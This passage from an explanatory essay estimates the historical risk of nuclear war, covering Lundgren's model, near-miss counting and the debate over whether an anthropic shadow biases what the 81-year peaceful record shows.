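He then assumed that nuclear war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. The chance of a provocation therefore had to be 42.7%. His prior is equivalent to having already seen 0.5 crises with a provocation and 0.672 without, since 0.5/1.172 = 42.7%. The real crisis passed without a provocation, which lowers the chance of one to 0.5/2.172, or 23%. His revised estimate of the chance that the crisis would end in nuclear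 war is half of that, 11.5%.

One peaceful outcome cut the estimate almost in half because Lundgren gave the combined opinions of Kennedy and Bundy barely more weight than one crisis. If he had treated them as better informed, the estimate would have stayed nearer 21%. He assumed that all the other Cold War crises together carried as much risk as the Cuban missile crisis, which brought the total risk from crises to 14.3%.

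Most of his estimate comes from mishaps such as false alarms and faulty computer chips. He weighted them by how easily someone could have taken them for an attack, with a missile warning counting five times as much as an ordinary mishap during a crisis. This gave 100 units of risk. His prior was a 10% chance per unit that somebody would mistake the mishap for an attack. He counted one such mistake, so the estimate fell to 1.4% per unit. This put the chance that a mishap would cause a nuclear war during the Cold War at 34.9%.

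The single mistake was the Petrov incident. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, reported a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence that it was one. Lundgren counts this as a failure because Soviet procedures required Petrov to pass the warning on as real. One could as easily count it as a success, since a person checked the machine and got the right answer. Leaving out the Petrov incident lowers the mishap risk from 34.9% to 14.6%, while leaving out Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders, lowers it only to 33.2%.

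Lundgren estimates that crises and mishaps together created a 44.3% chance of nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. This estimate counts only dangerous events that took place. His second estimate also allows for bad luck in the number and timing of crises, and for a large conventional war that turns nuclear. It is 60.9%, or 2.1% a year, and he gives the same total for the first 66 years of the nuclear age. Timing matters in this model because both superpowers later came under pressure to launch as soon as they detected an attack. Lundgren puts the chance of a crisis like the Cuban one ending in nuclear war at 14.1% in 1962 and 36.9% after the mid-1970s.

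Both estimates depend heavily on their inputs. When Lundgren halved or doubled all seven main inputs to the first, the 44.3% fell to 7.3% or rose to 91.2%, which is roughly 0.2% to 5.4% a year. Doing the same with the ten inputs to the second gave 16.4% to 94.7%. He warns readers against picking whichever end they like, and he is right that the extremes require every input to err in the same direction. Even so, the top of the range is higher than the number of years without nuclear war alone allows, and the bottom is no more precise than Hellman's guess.

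### Why counting near misses adds so little

Another approach is to count close calls instead of relying on judgements. In 2022 one forecaster took a list of 16 close calls since 1953 and applied the rule of succession twice, first to estimate how often close calls happen and then how often they end in a detonation. This gave a 24% chance of a close call each year and a 5.8% chance that a close call leads to a detonation. Multiplying them gives a 1.4% chance of a detonation each year.

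The first figure is right, since 17/71 is 24%. The second should be 1/18, or 5.6%, which makes the product 1.3%. Nuño Sempere got 1.4% from the peaceful years alone, so including the 16 incidents barely changes the estimate.

This happens with any list. For k near misses in n years, none of which led to war, the two steps multiply to

(k+1)/(n+2) × 1/(k+2) = (k+1)/(k+2) × 1/(n+2)

The first fraction on the right is close to 1 unless k is very small. Over 81 years, the estimated risk is 1.03% a year with five near misses, 1.14% with 16, and 1.19% with 60. The upper limit is 1/83, or 1.2%, which is Laplace's estimate when near misses are ignored. Each extra near miss raises the estimated frequency of near misses, but because it ended safely, it also lowers the estimated chance that a near miss leads to war. The two effects almost cancel.

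The cancellation stops when there is another way to estimate how likely a near miss was to escalate. If near misses occur at a rate of 24% a year, a 10% chance of escalation implies a 2.4% annual rate of nuclear war, and a 1% chance implies 0.24%. So research on a single incident, such as the one aboard B-59, can improve the estimate more than a longer list of near misses. Hellman also suggests using war games to estimate the later steps. In 2018 the head of US Strategic Command described one that ended in global nuclear war. Such games are evidence about what officers might do, although the players face no real danger.

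### Too many lucky escapes

In December 2021, Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord on her podcast *Rationally Speaking* that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. Taken together, those estimates would make it surprising that no war happened, which led her to doubt them. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest something has gone wrong. He said that assigning probabilities to past events whose outcome is known is extremely difficult, and that very little had been written about how to do it.

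The arithmetic supports her doubt. If each of 16 independent near misses had a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, all 16 would end safely only 1% of the time, and even 11 would all end safely less than 5% of the time. At 2% each, all 16 would end safely 72% of the time. The peaceful outcome therefore favours 2% over 25% by about 72 to 1.

But it only counts against 25% as the typical figure for a near miss. Suppose the Cuban crisis had a 42% chance of ending in nuclear war, the middle of Kennedy's range, and the other 15 near misses had a 1% chance each. The chance of getting through all 16 without a nuclear war would be about 50%. Galef could be right about one or two incidents, as long as most of the others were much safer than they look.

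The near misses may also have had something in common, such as leaders who were more cautious than anyone realised. Suppose that, before the first crisis, it was equally likely that every near miss had a 1% chance of escalating or that every one had a 49% chance. The risk from each, judged in advance, would have been 25%, yet the chance of surviving all 16 would have been 43%. Someone who held that view in 1945 would have no reason to be surprised that nuclear war hasn't happened, but would now have to drop the 25% estimate, because after 16 safe outcomes the chance of escalation was almost certainly 1% each time. This reasoning treats survival as ordinary evidence, which it may not be if a war would have left fewer people to look back on it.

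## Whether our own survival distorts the record

People often object to arguments from the 81 years without nuclear war by saying that we could not have observed any other record. If a Cold War crisis had ended in a war that killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so anyone who counts them will find no such war, however dangerous the period was. Philosophers call this kind of distortion an observation selection effect. If the objection is right, we can't use the record to rule out even an annual rate of 10%, although the chance of 81 years without nuclear war at that rate had seemed to be only 1 in 5,000.

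The point confuses even people who think about such questions a lot. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong reports asking seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether our surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He thinks it obviously is, but five of the seven got it wrong, and he had only realised it himself a few months earlier.

### The 2010 argument

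In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect and gave a formula for it. They consider a catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, that had probability P of happening in some past period and that humanity would have survived with probability Q.

Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them the volcano never erupts. On the other 500 it does, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with anyone on them, and on 50 of those, or 1 in 11, people find an eruption in their past. In general this share is

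PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

The top is the chance of an eruption that people survive, and the bottom is the chance that people are around at all. Dividing the true chance P by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

Here the factor is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5, so they conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times what people would estimate from their own past. The factor grows without limit as Q, the chance that humanity survives the event, nears zero. They therefore think history is no guide to the chance of an event that would certainly have killed everyone.

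Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an old argument that particle colliders are safe. The argument is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with far more energy than any collider can produce, and both are still here. They reply that this record should not reassure anyone, since no one would be around to observe it if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

Their paper is mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They name nuclear war as a possible threat to humanity's survival but give no estimate for it. Others extended the argument to the Cold War. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), Jeff Kaufman describes the usual version, which concerns mutually assured destruction (MAD), the threat that any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. According to this argument, the Cold War tested whether MAD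 works, but nobody would have survived to see it fail, so we don't know how well it worked.

### The missing half of the calculation

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but argues that it doesn't solve the problem risk analysts face. Someone who knows that the chance of an eruption is one half can use the formula to predict how often survivors will find one in their past, but risk analysts know how often eruptions have happened and want to estimate the chance.

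Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They consider whether the rate is 1 in 11 per period, which matches what they found, or 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. As before, each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors.

If they take their survival for granted, the record favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. Among people who have survived 11 periods, the chance of exactly one eruption is 39% if the rate is 1 in 2, and 10% if it is 1 in 11. But their survival is also evidence, because it was far from guaranteed. The chance of surviving all 11 periods was 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one, which favours the lower rate by 281 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

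Tossing an ordinary coin gives the same answer. One head in 11 tosses favours a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin by 72 to 1. The results match because, if Q is the chance of surviving one eruption, the chance of surviving k eruptions is Q^k whatever the eruption rate, so it cancels when one compares two rates. The historical frequency is therefore as good a guide to the eruption rate as it would be if eruptions were harmless.

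Thomas describes the 2010 mistake as a form of base-rate neglect, like that of a doctor who interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is. Thomas finds the same mistake in Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), on disasters that destroy whole planets, and in Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), on natural extinction risks. Toby Crisford had earlier made much the same argument by comparing extinction with a harmless change in the colour of the sky.

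Armstrong suggests that the mistake is so tempting because it starts from a true premise, that if we are discussing the Cold War, humanity survived it, however dangerous it was. But this premise gives the chance that we survived, given that we are discussing it. The question was how dangerous the Cold War was, given that we survived, and people are more likely to survive a safe cold war than a dangerous one.

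Survivors can still be a misleading sample, depending on how they are selected. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it.

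### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

To decide which kind of sample we are, Thomas compares two observers. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could have ended all life. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no such danger, and has learned Earth's history. She could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, but Jack could not. For Jill, Earth's long survival is clearly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

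Suppose Jack and Jill now tell each other everything they know. Both then know how eruptions work, how many there have been, and that Jack lives on Earth and Jill on Mars. The only other thing each knows is "I am Jack" or "I am Jill". Those are the only two possibilities whatever the rate of eruptions, so learning which is true can't favour one rate over another. So if Jill should believe that the rate is low, Jack should too.

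In the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that introduced Thomas's paper, Will Howard objected that Jack and Jill should at least act differently. In his game, they draw balls from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. Jack's draws are all real, while Jill's are only practice until the last one. After many rounds, each has to choose between one more real draw and a fixed 10% chance of extinction. Any Jack who gets this far has seen only green balls, so he will conclude that his jar is safe even when it isn't. Howard thought Jack would do better to stick with his original estimate.

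He withdrew the objection after simulating the game, and an example shows why. Suppose 1,000 Jacks have jars in which 20% of the balls are red, and another 1,000 have jars with 2%. After ten rounds, about 107 Jacks with dangerous jars and 817 with safe ones are still alive. If they all draw again, about 4% of them die. If they still assume the original average risk of 11%, they choose the fixed option and 10% die. The surviving Jacks with dangerous jars do misjudge their risk, but there are few of them.

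Thomas's argument treats the chance of an eruption like any other known chance, an assumption that philosophers dispute. An eruption affects how many people will ever exist, and some theories of how to reason from one's own existence imply that such a chance should be treated differently.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers in your world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence that the world has many observers, so you weight each possible world by how many observers it has.

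The two rules can disagree sharply. Suppose that humanity will number either 200 billion or 200 trillion people in total, that both totals are equally likely beforehand, and that you are among the first 200 billion. SSA favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, because only 1 in 1,000 people would be that early if the total were 200 trillion. This reasoning is called the doomsday argument. SIA starts out favouring the larger total by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the effect and leaves the odds even.

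Jessica Taylor worked through a Cold War example in which the rules agree. Suppose the world was equally likely to be a dangerous one, where humanity had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War, or a safer one, where it had a 90% chance. A billion people live before the Cold War and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find yourself living after it.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the chance of finding yourself alive after the Cold War is the world's chance of surviving multiplied by 1/2, since half of the people in any surviving world live after the Cold War. That gives 1% × 1/2 in the dangerous world and 90% × 1/2 in the safer one, a ratio of 90 to 1 in favour of the safer world.

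With SIA, you first weight the worlds by their average populations, 1.01 billion for the dangerous world and 1.9 billion for the safer one, which favours the safer world by nearly 2 to 1. A smaller share of the safer world's people live before the Cold War, so finding yourself after it favours that world by another factor of about 48. The combined odds are again 90 to 1.

The rules agree because only the worlds that survived are left to consider, and these all have two billion people. A believer in the shadow would leave the odds at even, which neither rule supports. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and argues that reasoning about selection needs no special rules for observers, because the same structure applies to anything one might or might not have selected.

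### A small gap between the rules

In the comments on Rose's post, Lukas Finnveden found a case where the two rules differ. Suppose every planet has the same risk of extinction after the first period of history, either 50% or 10%, and the two are equally likely. Each planet has one observer per period and lasts for at most two periods. You find yourself in the second period. If there is only one planet, both rules lower the probability that the risk is 50% from 0.5 to 0.357. If there are two planets, SIA still gives 0.357, but SSA gives 0.385.

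This happens because SSA depends on your share of all observers. If the other planet died out, you are one of three observers instead of one of four. That makes your position slightly more probable in worlds where a planet has died out, and such worlds are more common when the risk is high. The gap grows with the number of planets, but even with a vast number the SSA figure would reach only 0.413. Because that is below 0.5, survival would still be evidence of safety.

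Another commenter, Trammell, replied that this gap comes from the doomsday argument, not from a shadow. The numbers in Finnveden's case support him. In the first period, before there is any survival to learn from, the higher risk already has a probability of 0.57 under SSA, compared with 0.5 under SIA. Reaching the second period then divides the odds of the higher risk by 2.1 under SSA and by 1.8 under SIA. Someone who follows SSA therefore learns more from survival, but ends up slightly more pessimistic because they started out more pessimistic. Finnveden found this reply convincing.

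SSA requires a reference class, the group of observers from which you count as a random pick. The full shadow returns in one case, when there are many inhabited planets and your reference class contains only people at the same stage of history as you. Everyone in this class lives on a planet that has survived so far, whatever the risk, so finding yourself on one is no evidence about the risk.

This reference class is hard to justify. Nobody knows what the "same stage" would mean for an alien civilisation, and Finnveden, who suggested the class, called it a wild one to assume. He also noticed that Ćirković and colleagues never mention reference classes. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the result might be no weirder than other paradoxes in the field, while Trammell expected that any rule that restored the shadow would have stranger consequences than SSA or SIA. *On the foundations of anthropic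 reasoning* (2026) notes that choosing a reference class remains a general problem for such theories. The shadow therefore can't be ruled out, but it would be a serious worry only if there were a positive argument for this particular class.

### Wars that leave survivors

Even if the shadow were real, it would be weaker for nuclear war than for the destruction of the planet. Kaufman points out that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed billions of people but left many alive. He estimates the resulting bias as roughly today's population divided by what it would have been after such a war. For a single bomb dropped in a regional conflict, the two populations would be almost the same, so many events that count as nuclear war in the broad sense need almost no correction.

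For larger wars, one can grant the shadow for the sake of argument and see how much it would change. This means taking your own existence as given and asking how likely someone who exists today is to find no nuclear war in their past. Let P be the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 81 years, and Q the chance of being here today if there was one. The 2010 formula gives the chance of finding a war in your past, so the chance of finding none is

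(1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ)

If the annual rate is p, then 1 − P is (1 − p)^81, the likelihood used from the start. The results are:

| Q, the chance of being here after a war | Chance of a peaceful record at 1% a year | Chance of a peaceful record at 5% a year | Odds favouring 1% over 5% | Upper bound on the annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shadow) | 44% | 1.6% | 28 to 1 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 3.1% | 20 to 1 | 4.4% |
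| 0.1 | 89% | 14% | 6.5 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | even | none |

Even if a war would have halved your chance of being here (Q = 0.5), the record is still strong evidence against high rates. At 5% a year, someone alive today would have a 97% chance of finding a nuclear war in their history. The evidence disappears only when Q is zero. Selection also explains little about the near misses that puzzled Julia Galef. With 16 near misses, each with a 25% chance of causing a war, the chance of finding a peaceful record rises from 1% to only 2% when Q is 0.5, and to 9% when Q is 0.1.

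Using Kaufman's ratio, a Q of 0.1 means that about 800 million people would be alive today after a war, fewer than in 1800. That would take enormous losses followed by a very slow recovery, or a very recent war. Counting only people who are likely to think about this question is no easier to defend than the last choice of reference class, but it could support a lower value, since a war would have destroyed many universities and left survivors with more urgent concerns.

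Q need not be close to zero for a particular person born since 1945. A war would have changed who met whom and which children were born, but so would countless changes that had nothing to do with war, and most peaceful histories don't contain that person either. Q depends on how much rarer such a person would be after a war than after peace, and Kaufman's ratio is a reasonable guide to that.

Including Q in the calculation has the odd consequence that two people can share everything they know and still disagree about how strong the evidence from the same 81 years is. Someone whose family has always lived in Washington, a likely target, would have been less likely to be here after a war than someone whose family lived in New Zealand. Suppose that Q is 0.1 for the American and 0.5 for the New Zealander. The American should then think that the record favours a risk of 1% a year over 5% by 6.5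 to 1, and the New Zealander by 20 to 1. Like Jack and Jill, they disagree even though it is hard to name anything about the risk of nuclear war that one of them knows and the other doesn't.
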